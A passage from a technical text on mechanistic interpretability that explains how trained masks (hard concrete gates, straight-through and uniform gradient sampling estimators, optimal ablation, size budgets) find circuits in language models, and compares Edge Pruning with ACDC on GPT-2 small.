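Larger groups need a higher starting keep-probability. Suppose a behaviour needs ten components at once and $\lambda = 0.05$, so the penalty for keeping all ten is 0.5, well below the loss from failing. If every keep-probability is $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to each one is $\lambda - p^9$, because a component helps only when the other nine are present. At $p = 0.5$, $p^9$ is about 0.002, so gradient descent removes the whole group, but at $p = 0.9$, $p^9$ is about 0.39 and the group is kept.

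So it is safer to start near the full model. Li and Janson start every edge at a keep-probability of 0.73, which would be only just high enough to keep the group of ten, since $0.73^9$ is about 0.06. Random starting values gave them worse circuits, because the results stayed too close to the random start. In *ConSA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train masks that choose between full attention and attention to recent tokens only. They start every mask close to full attention so that a head should switch only when switching doesn't increase the loss.

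A high starting value can also cause problems. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the AND pair isn't worth keeping, but training from 0.9 keeps it anyway. If the trained parameter is the log-odds of $p$, as is common, every gradient includes a factor of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ this is about 0.01, so training begins very slowly.

Starting with high keep-probabilities and moving them all together resembles greedy deletion without the fixed order. In the earlier example, either $x$ alone or $y$ and $z$ together produce a behaviour, and greedy deletion can end up keeping the larger set, $y$ and $z$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and every keep-probability at 0.9, the slope is $-0.09$ for $x$ and $+0.01$ for $y$ and $z$, so gradient descent keeps $x$ and drops the other two.

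The trained mask also finds the best set of three components in the five-component example where the gradient scores failed, $F = (a + b - ab) + cd + 0.1e$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and starting probabilities of 0.9, $c$ and $d$ rise to 1, $e$ falls to 0, and noise determines whether $a$ or $b$ is kept. For the behaviour $ab + cd - abcd$, where every score was 0 at both the intact and the ablated model, the four probabilities first approach a saddle point where they are equal. The unstable direction there raises one pair and lowers the other, so gradient descent ends with a complete pair, either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$.

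### Why sampling blocks the gradient

The argument so far assumed exact slopes, but for a real network the expected loss is an average over $2^N$ masks, and a researcher can only sample some of them. To sample an entry $m_i$, a computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets $m_i = 1$ if $u < p_i$. A tiny change in $p_i$ almost never changes the result, so the derivative of $m_i$ with respect to $p_i$ is 0 wherever it exists. Backpropagation through the sampled mask therefore gives a gradient of 0 for the loss, leaving only the gradient of the penalty.

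The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, doesn't differentiate through the mask at all. It uses the identity

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[L(m)\left(\frac{m_i}{p_i} - \frac{1 - m_i}{1 - p_i}\right)\right].$$

This method runs the model with random masks and raises $p_i$ if the loss tends to be lower when component $i$ is present. The gradient estimate is correct on average and needs only forward passes, but it is very noisy. Suppose the loss is around 1, $p_i = 0.5$, and keeping component $i$ lowers the loss by 0.01. Each sample then gives an estimate of about $+2$ or $-2$, while the true average is $-0.01$. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect takes about 40,000 samples.

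Subtracting a running average of the loss makes the estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value. But if the random on-off choices for the other components still make the loss vary by 0.1, the estimate needs about 400 samples. Li and Janson tried a score-function estimate for circuits and got poor results, which they attribute to this variation from the other edges.

### Concrete and hard concrete gates

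A coin flip can also be written as a threshold on random noise. If $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha$ is positive with probability $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The concrete distribution, which Maddison, Mnih and Teh introduced in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), replaces the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. For a single on-off choice, the sample is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

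Some researchers call this a Gumbel-sigmoid, because the noise term has the same distribution as the difference between two Gumbel random variables. The trainable parameter is $\log\alpha$, and all the randomness is in $u$, so gradients can pass from the loss through $s$ to $\log\alpha$. The temperature $\beta$ controls how close $s$ tends to be to 0 or 1. As $\beta$ approaches 0, $s$ becomes a random choice between 0 and 1, and the useful gradients disappear. At higher temperatures the gradients have low variance, but they are computed for a smoothed objective, so they are biased estimates of the gradients of the on-off objective.

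A concrete sample is never exactly 0 or 1. Every component therefore leaks a little of its signal, and the count of non-zero entries is always $N$. Louizos and colleagues solved this with the hard concrete gate, which stretches the sample to an interval slightly wider than 0 to 1 and clips the ends:

$$\bar s = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s)), \qquad \gamma < 0,\ \zeta > 1.$$

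With $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, any $s$ below 1/12 gives a mask entry of exactly 0, and any $s$ above 11/12 gives exactly 1.

The expected penalty is the probability that the gate isn't 0. That happens when $s > -\gamma/(\zeta - \gamma)$, or equivalently when the noise $\log u - \log(1-u)$ exceeds $\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta) - \log\alpha$. The probability is

$$P(m \ne 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

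For $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, this is $\sigma\big(\tfrac{2}{3}\log 11\big) = \sigma(1.60) \approx 0.83$, while the gate's average value is only 0.5. The penalty is higher because an entry of 0.1 adds as much to it as an entry of 1, which removes the incentive to keep components at a low level.

| $\log\alpha$ | Probability of exactly 0 | Probability of a value in between | Probability of exactly 1 |
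|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

When clipping sets a gate to exactly 0 or 1, a small change in $\log\alpha$ doesn't move the gate, so that sample contributes nothing to the gradient of the loss. At $\log\alpha = -3$, only about one sample in five provides any information about whether the component is useful, while the penalty pushes the gate down at every step.

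Settings don't always carry over between implementations. In Bhaskar and colleagues' formula for edge masks, the temperature scales only the noise, not $\log\alpha$. They also use the value 2/3, but they multiply the noise by it, so a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ is non-zero with probability 0.97.

Two experiments compared hard concrete gates with a score-function estimator that subtracts a running average. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that control whether a verb is singular or plural in an LSTM (an older type of language model) with 1,300 hidden units. Their mask marks which neurons to overwrite. With hard concrete gates, the search took half an hour and selected 4.3 neurons on average, and overwriting them changed the verb in 92 per cent of cases. At the same sparsity setting, the score-function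 search took 3.6 hours and selected 6.0 neurons, which changed the verb in 88 per cent of cases. A looser setting raised the success rate to 100 per cent, but the search selected 20 neurons and took 5.2 hours.

In the other experiment, from *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues masked the words of a sentence instead of a model's components. They used exhaustive search on a small sentiment classifier to find the optimal masks for comparison. Hard concrete masks were optimal for 33 per cent of sentences, and score-function masks for 9 per cent. Even hard concrete masks therefore missed the optimum for most sentences, although the search was far smaller than one over the heads of GPT-2 small.

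### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses a truly binary mask in the forward pass and pretends in the backward pass that the threshold wasn't there. If $h$ is the binary sample and $s$ is a smooth version of it, the code computes

$$m = s + \mathrm{stopgrad}(h - s),$$

where stopgrad tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The value of $m$ is exactly $h$, while its gradient is that of $s$. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The name now covers several variants. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) separates a crude version, which sets the threshold's derivative to 1, from one that approximates the difference between a unit's two states.

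No signal leaks through an ablated component, because the model only runs with binary masks. But the estimate uses the slope of the loss at $m_i = 0$ or $m_i = 1$, which may differ from the change in loss between them. For the earlier loss $(1-m)^2$, with $p$ itself as the smooth version, the slope is 0 when the component is in and $-2$ when it is out. The average slope is therefore $-2(1-p)$, while the true difference is $-1$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the right answer is $p = 1$, but training settles at $p = 0.8$, the same partial value that the L1 mask reached.

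The bias disappears for the toy pairs, whose loss is linear in each entry. The 2013 paper guarantees the right sign only for a single layer, so in deeper networks even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. *MuProp* (2015) reports that an unbiased estimator did significantly better on some tasks. Still, the biased method often works. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) combines hard samples with a concrete-style backward pass to fit simulations of random reactions, and finds it effective despite the bias.

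### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson's method, uniform gradient sampling, comes from asking which fractional values would give the right slope. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the effect of switching component $i$ on is the average slope between 0 and 1:

$$L(m_i = 1) - L(m_i = 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\, dm_i.$$

So if $m_i$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ and all the other entries are binary samples, the gradient with respect to $m_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the difference needed to optimise the coin-flip objective. For the loss $(1-m)^2$, the slope $-2(1-m)$ averages to $-1$, which is the change in loss from $m=0$ to $m=1$. This is close to the slow form of integrated gradients, which moves one component at a time, except that the rest of the model is a random circuit from the current distribution rather than the intact network.

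Doing this for one component at a time would take too long, so Li and Janson make a minority of entries fractional in each sample. With $w = p_i(1 - p_i)$, the entry is

- a uniform random number between 0 and 1 with probability $w$;
- exactly 1 with probability $p_i - w/2$;
- exactly 0 with probability $1 - p_i - w/2$.

At $p_i = 0.8$, these probabilities are 0.16, 0.72 and 0.12. The share of fractional values never exceeds a quarter, and it shrinks as it becomes clearer whether a component should be kept or removed. To update $p_i$, the method averages the loss gradient over only the samples where entry $i$ was fractional. Li and Janson typically use batches of 60 samples, from five prompts with 12 random masks each.

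The remaining error comes from several mask entries being fractional at once, since partially ablating one component can change the gradient for another. Li and Janson assume that this interference is small. They also suggest that hard concrete gates work because they too sample gradients across partial ablations, and that the L0 penalty is a less convincing explanation. On this view, a hard concrete gate is a rougher version of their method, because its fractional values aren't uniform.

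### Training the stand-in values

Gradient descent can also choose the stand-in values. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation harms a model. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, and it may also insert misleading information, for instance by making the model treat the prompt as a different one. Only the deletion says anything about the component's importance. To reduce the second effect, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

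$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\text{model with } z_i = a,\ \text{full model})\big].$$

Optimal ablation uses the constant stand-in that gives the lowest expected loss. Its expected loss is never higher than that of any other method whose stand-in is independent of the prompt, including zero ablation, mean ablation and values from an unrelated random prompt. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with stand-in $a$. A method that draws its stand-in at random has an expected loss equal to the average of $g$ over those draws, which can't be below the minimum of $g$. The result doesn't cover stand-ins from a matched altered prompt, because those depend on the original prompt and may carry information about it.

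On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block caused only 11 per cent as much loss as zero ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Of the methods Li and Janson compared, optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to the one from matched altered prompts (rank correlation 0.91).

There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers start from the component's mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025) did this for its circuit-discovery benchmark before the search began, training each component's constant separately for up to 1,000 steps. But the best constant for one component can depend on which others are absent, so Li and Janson train the constants together with the mask. They update a constant only from samples in which its mask entry is exactly 0, because a value that works well in a blend may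 be a poor replacement on its own.

Trained constants could produce the behaviour themselves, so Li and Janson tested random circuits of 400 to 500 edges on the indirect object task. After the constants were trained briefly, these circuits had an average divergence of 2.72 from the full model, compared with 0.18 for the circuit their method selected. Constants alone can't make an arbitrary set of edges do the task, but they did help the random circuits, which had a divergence of 4.53 under mean ablation.

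### The training loop

The steps below train hard concrete gates on a frozen model. Other estimators change only how the mask is sampled and how the gradient reaches the mask's parameters.

1. Choose the prompts, the type of component, the stand-ins and the loss, such as the divergence from the full model's output. Freeze all the model's weights.
2. Give each component a parameter $\log\alpha_i$, and set them all to the same positive value so that the circuit starts close to the full model.
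3. Take a batch of prompts and run the full model on them to get the target outputs. If the stand-ins come from altered prompts, run the model on those too and store the activations.
4. Draw a random $u_i$ for each component and compute its gate $m_i$.
5. Run the model again, replacing each activation with $m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\tilde z_i$ as the computation reaches it.
6. Add the loss to the penalty, $\lambda\sum_i \sigma\big(\log\alpha_i - \beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)\big)$.
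7. Backpropagate and update the $\log\alpha_i$. With optimal ablation, also update the constants of the components whose gates were exactly 0.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until the gates settle, then round them to 0 or 1 and measure the faithfulness of the rounded circuit.

Researchers can use the same loop to look for components to remove. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two losses, one that discourages the model from completing private data and one that preserves its ordinary predictions. It also penalises the number of neurons switched off.

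One backward pass gives the gradients for every gate, so the number of passes per step doesn't grow with the number of components. Training still takes many steps. Li and Janson train for 10,000 batches and give the total time for GPT-2 small as one to two hours on one GPU, about the same as ACDC.

Edge masks need more memory than node masks. Each component may read a different mixture of earlier outputs, so Bhaskar and colleagues store all those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. They also had trouble reaching small circuits with edge gates alone, so they added a gate for each node and multiplied each edge's gate by the gate of the node it leaves. Closing a node's gate then removes all the edges leading out of that node.

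## Holding the mask to a budget and making it binary

The size of a trained mask depends on the penalty $\lambda$, and some of its entries may lie between 0 and 1. A researcher who wants a circuit of exactly 20 heads therefore needs ways to control the mask's size and to turn its values into zeros and ones.

### Sweeping the penalty

One way to reach a chosen size is to train a mask for each of many values of $\lambda$ and pick the run that comes closest. But a penalty can skip a size altogether, as an earlier example showed, even with perfect optimisation. For a larger case, suppose component $a$ is worth 0.35 alone, $b$ and $c$ are worth 0.6 together but nothing apart, and $d$ is worth 0.05, so that the loss is

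$$L = 1 - 0.35a - 0.6bc - 0.05d.$$

The table gives the best circuit of each size and its total of loss and penalty.

| Best circuit | Loss | $\lambda = 0.04$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.32$ | $\lambda = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| $a$ | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.85 | **0.97** | 1.05 |
| $b, c$ | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| $a, b, c$ | 0.05 | 0.17 | **0.65** | 1.01 | 1.25 |
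| all four | 0.00 | **0.16** | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

The circuit of two components never has the lowest total. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the circuits of one and three components tie at 0.95, while the circuit of $b$ and $c$ has a total of 1.00. Raising $\lambda$ slightly selects the circuit of one component, and lowering it slightly selects the circuit of three.

On a graph of loss against size, a size penalty can select only circuits on the lower convex hull, the shape a string would take if pulled tight beneath the points. The line from one component to three passes through a loss of 0.35 at size two. The best two-component circuit has a loss of 0.40, which is above the line, so no penalty will select it. AND groups tend to produce skipped sizes like this because their first members reduce the loss little or not at all until the group is complete.

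Real sweeps also show large jumps. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, pruned BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, using hard concrete gates and a fixed penalty. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014, the number of heads fell from 30 to 11. At other points in the sweep, the number of heads rose as $\lambda$ increased. The convex hull can't explain these increases, because an exact optimum never keeps more heads when the penalty rises, so they must come from imperfect training.

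Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. One network kept more than 80 per cent of its gates active over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, then dropped abruptly to below 40 per cent. In a smaller network, they repeatedly halved a range of penalties to find one that would keep half the gates active. Getting within one percentage point took at least six complete training runs, even though their starting values lay on either side of the target.

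A sweep is more useful when the researcher doesn't have a size in mind. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the language model LLaMA-13B that copy a variable's value in simple arithmetic problems. By varying $\lambda$, they found that the smallest set that did well on both of their tests had about ten of the 1,640 heads and MLP blocks.

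### A penalty that adjusts during training

Instead of guessing $\lambda$, a researcher can set a target and let the penalty rise for as long as the mask is too large. Let $g$ be the average probability that a gate isn't 0, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of components allowed. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[L(m)] + \mu\,(g - \varepsilon),$$

where $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that training adjusts to enforce a constraint. Gallego-Posada and colleagues start it at 0. At each step, gradient descent updates the gates, and the multiplier changes according to

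$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(g - \varepsilon)\big).$$

For example, if 90 per cent of gates are active, the target is 50 per cent and $\eta$ is 0.01, then $\mu$ rises by 0.004 per step and reaches 4 after 1,000 steps. Because $g$ is a share, the penalty per component is $\mu$ divided by the number of components, which is about 0.028 for 144 heads when $\mu$ is 4.

The multiplier $\mu$ can overshoot. If the active share then falls to 45 per cent, $\mu$ declines by only 0.0005 per step and takes 8,000 steps to return to 0. Meanwhile, it keeps removing components that the budget allows. Gallego-Posada and colleagues avoid this by resetting $\mu$ to 0 as soon as the mask meets the target. The mask may then grow slightly past the limit, which makes $\mu$ rise again.

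With targets of 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent, their method left a large image classifier with 90.4, 70.8, 50.2 and 30.3 per cent of its gates active, each from a single run. They trained the weights along with the gates, so the experiment shows that the method controls size, but not that it finds good circuits in a frozen model.

Bhaskar and colleagues use a multiplier to find circuits in frozen language models. With $s$ for the share of edges removed and $t$ for the target, they add

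$$\mu_1 (t - s) + \mu_2 (t - s)^2$$

to the loss and adjust both coefficients during training. The target rises steadily from 0 for the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the circuit shrinks gradually.

The squared term can make a size off the convex hull optimal. In the example with four components, suppose the objective includes a linear penalty of 0.3 per component plus $\mu_2(n - 2)^2$, where $n$ is the circuit's size. The circuits of one and three components then each have an objective value of $0.95 + \mu_2$, while the value for $b$ and $c$ is still 1.00. Any $\mu_2$ above 0.05 makes $b$ and $c$ the best choice.

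Edge Pruning, however, usually removes slightly fewer edges than its target specifies, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting $t$ above 1 for very small circuits. They used targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. A run cannot remove more than all the edges, so it never reaches a target above 1, and the pressure to remove more never stops. At a given target, 12 runs with different random starting points gave circuits of very similar size.

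The multiplier's learning rate replaces $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to penalise size too little or too much for a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reverses a list, and solved this by training for longer, with 6,000 steps.

A budget can apply to the whole network or to each layer separately. Chen and colleagues compared the two for their masks over attention types. With half the heads restricted to recent tokens, the model averaged 49.1 on their benchmarks with separate layer budgets and 48.1 with one shared budget. Any mask that meets every layer's budget also meets the shared one, so the shared budget allows the better model too. The difference probably comes from how training searches for a mask or how well the result generalises. In circuit discovery, equal budgets for all layers would be hard to justify, because a circuit may be concentrated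 in a few layers.

### A budget met only on average

These methods limit the mask's expected size, which changes smoothly with the gates' parameters. But random masks can often exceed a budget even when their average size is within it. If each of 144 heads has an independent 18 per cent chance of being kept, circuits have about 26 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6.

For the AND pair, such a mask can get a lower loss than any binary mask within the budget. With a budget of one component, every allowed binary mask has a loss of 1, since the behaviour needs both components. A mask that keeps each component independently with probability 1/2 has an expected size of 1, so it meets the budget. It keeps both components a quarter of the time, and only these samples, which exceed the budget, have a loss of 0. The rest have a loss of 1, so the average loss is 3/4.

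An earlier argument showed that the coin-flip objective always has a binary optimum, because each probability can move to 0 or 1 without raising the total. A budget blocks those moves, since raising one probability means lowering another. Let the two probabilities be $\tfrac12 + t$ and $\tfrac12 - t$, which always sum to 1. The expected losses are

$$L_{\text{AND}} = \tfrac34 + t^2, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = \tfrac14 - t^2.$$

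The AND pair does best at $t = 0$, where each component is independently present with probability $\tfrac12$, while the OR pair does best at $t = \pm\tfrac12$, where one component is always present and the other always absent.

The OR result extends to all submodular scores, where components have diminishing returns. You can shift probability from one component to another until at most one mask entry is fractional, without raising the expected loss. If the budget is a whole number and the mask uses all of it, that entry must be 0 or 1 too. The guarantee does not cover behaviours that need several components together.

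A squared penalty can make the fractional solution stable. For the AND pair, consider

$$1 - pq + \mu(p + q - 1) + \phi(p + q - 1)^2$$

with $\mu = \tfrac12$. If $\phi$ is above 1/4, the two fair coins are a minimum and gradient descent can settle there. With no squared term, they are a saddle point. Both probabilities then tend to rise or fall together until the multiplier pushes them back, so training may oscillate. Gallego-Posada and colleagues, whose method has no squared term, warn of this risk but report that oscillations settled quickly in their experiments.

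Chen and colleagues argue that the expected and actual sizes agree at the end of training because hard concrete gates converge to 0 or 1. This convergence depends on the loss and on how far training moves the parameters, so the gate distribution alone doesn't guarantee it. With the AND pair, the loss can lead gradient descent to stop before the gates reach 0 or 1.

The expected size and the rounded size can differ considerably if the gates have not settled near 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues count each gate by its probability of being non-zero, but keep it in the final mask only if $\log\alpha$ is positive. With the usual hard concrete settings, a gate with $\log\alpha = -0.5$ has a 75 per cent chance of being non-zero, but rounding removes it. A hundred such gates would take up 75 places in the budget, and none would remain in the circuit. The rounded mask can also exceed the expected count,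 but by at most about 20 per cent, because every gate that survives rounding has at least an 83 per cent chance of being non-zero.

### Gates that select exactly k heads

Li and colleagues enforce the budget by sampling exactly $k$ heads. Each head has a trainable weight $w_i$. Their method adds Gumbel noise $n_i$ to each weight and keeps the $k$ heads with the highest totals, $r_i = w_i + n_i$. This is equivalent to drawing heads one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w_i}$.

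Taking the top $k$ has no useful gradient, so they replace it with $k$ rounds of softmax at a temperature $\tau$:

$$g_i^{(j)} = \frac{\exp(r_i^{(j)}/\tau)}{\sum_h \exp(r_h^{(j)}/\tau)}, \qquad r_i^{(j+1)} = r_i^{(j)} + \log\big(1 - g_i^{(j)}\big).$$

The first round uses $r_i^{(1)} = r_i$, and the final gate is the sum over rounds, $m_i = \sum_{j=1}^k g_i^{(j)}$. If the first round selects a head almost completely, $\log(1 - g_i)$ is a large negative number, so later rounds give that head almost no weight.

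Suppose three heads have totals of 2, 1 and 0, and $k = 2$. At $\tau = 1$, the gates are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. At $\tau = 0.1$, they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.00 to two decimal places. The gates always sum to 2, but they represent a choice of two heads only at a low temperature. At high temperatures, a gate can exceed 1.

The soft version therefore has the same weakness as an average budget. With $k = 1$ and equal totals, the AND pair gets two gates of 1/2. Its output is their product, 1/4, so the loss is 3/4, while a hard choice of one component always gives a loss of 1. Li and colleagues lower the temperature during training, which gradually removes the soft gates' advantage. In one BERT run with $k = 12$, the selected heads stopped changing after 14,000 steps, whereas they kept changing if the temperature wasn't lowered.

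They also tried a straight-through version, which uses the hard top $k$ in the forward pass. It performed about as well until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained, and it has fewer settings to tune.

Li and colleagues trained the model and the gates together in most of their comparisons, but in one version they froze the model, as circuit discovery does. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, the frozen version was over 70 per cent accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing heads in order of their gradient scores, recalculated along the way, left accuracy below 50 per cent. These figures measure task accuracy, not faithfulness to the full model.

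An exact-$k$ gate selects $k$ components even if fewer would be enough, so the researcher may still need to try several values of $k$. Each selected component also adds a round of softmax, so the soft version is better suited to selecting dozens of heads than thousands of edges.

### The binarisation gap

The binarisation gap is the change in faithfulness when a researcher rounds a trained mask to zeros and ones. In terms of loss, it is

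$$\Delta = L(\text{rounded mask}) - \mathbb{E}[L(\text{trained mask})].$$

Rounding can also change the circuit's size. Suppose training ends with each component of the AND pair having a 1/2 probability of being kept. Rounding both probabilities down to 0 raises the loss from 3/4 to 1. Rounding both up to 1 lowers the loss to 0 but makes the circuit twice as large as the budget allows. The gap between the loss before and after rounding is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the circuit's size before and after.

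Rounding a mask to binary can change its effect a lot when many entries are weak. Suppose ten identical components each add 1 to a signal, and the behaviour works if the signal is at least 4. A mask that sets each entry to 0.4 gives a signal of exactly 4, but rounding at 0.5 removes all ten components. Any four would be enough, but no threshold can select just four because all the entries are equal.

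Engineers pruning a network can multiply a fractional gate into the weights instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, as Gallego-Posada and colleagues do. But in circuit discovery, a fractional gate doesn't determine whether the component belongs to the circuit.

There is little published evidence on the size of the gap. Davies and colleagues report that rounding "typically has little effect" on how well their masks meet the tests, but give no figures. Gallego-Posada and colleagues show that the gap can be large when the gates learn too slowly. They trained a network to keep 70 per cent of the gates in each layer. With a gate learning rate of 0.1, the median values in the first layer all stayed fractional, so none of those gates would have been removed from the final network. With rates of 1 and 6, most medians moved to 0 or 1 and about 30 per cent of the gates were inactive, as intended.

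In their experiments, a network that started with 99 per cent of its gates active ended with a lower error than one that started with 92 per cent, although both reached the target of 70 per cent.

To reduce the gap, researchers usually lower the temperature gradually, because low temperatures make intermediate mask values rarer but also weaken the gradients. They can also train with binary masks by using the straight-through estimator. If those masks are random, a gap can remain because training averages over many circuits and the final circuit is only one of them.

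A penalty on intermediate values is another option. Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S³martCirc*, use soft masks in training and hard ones in evaluation, and add a term proportional to $v(1 - v)$ for each mask coefficient $v$. This term is 0 at both ends and largest at 1/2. Its effect is easy to see in the earlier example with a loss of $(1 - m)^2$ and a penalty of $\lambda m$, where training settled at a fractional value. Adding $m(1 - m)$ gives

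$$(1 - m)^2 + \lambda m + m(1 - m) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)m.$$

This is a straight line, so the minimum is at $m = 1$ if $\lambda$ is below 1 and at $m = 0$ if $\lambda$ is above 1. These are the same choices as in an on-off search.

Too strong a penalty can keep the mask close to its starting values. With $2m(1 - m)$ and $\lambda = 1.8$, the objective becomes $1 + 1.8m - m^2$. Starting from 0.95, gradient descent moves to $m = 1$, where the objective is 1.8, although removing the component ($m = 0$) would lower it to 1. Raising the penalty gradually allows the mask to change in response to the loss first. Zheng and colleagues didn't test their model without this penalty, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

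Davies and colleagues instead use an $\ell_{0.5}$ penalty, which in its usual form penalizes each entry by its square root. An entry of 0.1 adds about 0.32 to the penalty rather than 0.1, which discourages small nonzero values.

To choose the rounding threshold, Bhaskar and colleagues take the average of all the mask entries as the share to keep, then search for the threshold that keeps that share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. This method preserves the trained mask's size, but it doesn't check whether another threshold would give a more faithful circuit.

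A researcher can also improve the rounded circuit by discrete search. For a circuit of 26 heads out of 144, it takes 26 tests to try removing each head, and 3,068 to try swapping each head in the circuit for each one outside it. This would fix many cases where rounding kept the wrong one of two heads with nearly equal mask values. It wouldn't help if the circuit lacks two heads that are useful only together, unless the search also tries pairs.

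### Reporting the size of a circuit

A percentage of components means little without the unit and the total. The handmade indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,041 edges, which is 3.2 per cent of the model's edges. One of the circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B also has 1,041 edges, but that is 0.03 per cent of the edges in this larger model.

The total also depends on how researchers represent the network as a graph. GPT-2 small is usually said to have 32,491 edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate destinations. With a single input per head, it has 11,611. Node counts depend on a similar choice. Zheng and colleagues count a head and an MLP neuron as one node each, but in GPT-2 small a head has about 197,000 weights and a neuron about 1,500, not counting biases.

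Converting between edge and node counts requires the circuit itself. A circuit with 190 edges could be 20 nodes with every possible forward connection, or it could include most of the heads in GPT-2 small. In Edge Pruning, the share of edges that remain can be smaller than the share of open edge gates, because node gates remove edges too. If 5 per cent of edge gates and 60 per cent of node gates are open, and the two are independent, 3 per cent of the edges remain.

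For the same reason, the number of weights can fall faster than the number of active gates. Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that if one layer keeps 80 per cent of its outputs and the next keeps 70 per cent, the second layer retains 56 per cent of its weights. Their large classifier with about half its gates active kept 42 per cent of its weights and needed 58 per cent of the original computation. With a separate budget for each layer, it kept 43 per cent of its weights but needed 38 per cent of the computation.

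Researchers also measure circuit size at different stages. Zheng and colleagues count only after deleting every node that isn't connected to both the input and the output, a step that in some cases left other methods with no circuit at all. Comparisons between methods are easier to interpret if they include the number of nodes and edges after rounding and this clean-up, and list any components, such as MLP blocks, that stayed active but weren't part of the search.

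## What the methods find in language models, and how they compare

Researchers trained masks on language models before ACDC automated circuit discovery. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues put hard concrete gates on the attention heads of a translation model and trained the gates and the weights together. For English to Russian, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The model's BLEU score, which measures translation quality from 0 to 100, fell by only 0.15 points.

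De Cao, Schmid and colleagues later found that overwriting about four of an LSTM's 1,300 hidden units was usually enough to switch a verb between singular and plural. Davies and colleagues then trained one mask to meet two requirements. Given "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", the model should answer 7. Copying in the selected components' activations from a prompt with x = 4 should change the answer to 6, and copying them in from a prompt that asks for x − y should leave it at 7. A component that carries the value of x meets both requirements, but one that carries the finished answer fails the second, because it would change the 7 to a 3. About ten of LLaMA-13B's 1,640 heads and MLP blocks did well on both.

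None of these numbers is the size of a sufficient set in a frozen model, because Voita and colleagues retrained the weights and the other two groups overwrote the selected components while the rest of the model kept running. Most methods that followed ACDC do look for sufficient sets, usually of edges.

### Edge Pruning against ACDC and attribution patching

Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method, Edge Pruning, with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on four tasks in GPT-2 small. Two were versions of the indirect object task, one with a single template and one with 30. The third was completing a range of years with a later year, and the fourth was choosing a pronoun after a sentence such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't". All three methods replaced edges left out of a circuit with values from an altered prompt. Earlier studies had scored circuits on the same prompts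 used to find them, but Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate prompts for scoring. For the 30-template task, they used 200 prompts for training and 36,084 for testing.

On the single-template and pronoun tasks, Edge Pruning's larger circuits were about as faithful as those of the best alternative, and its very small ones were slightly more faithful. It was clearly better on the other two tasks. Its circuit for the 30-template task kept 1.2 per cent of the graph's 32,491 edges (about 390) and was as faithful as an ACDC circuit that kept 3.2 per cent (about 1,040). Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a single template, or a choice between "he" and "she", is simple enough for methods that test or score edges one at a time to handle.

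They also varied the number of prompts on the 30-template task, while each method kept about 3.4 per cent of the edges. The table gives the divergence from the full model and the running time on one GPU.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
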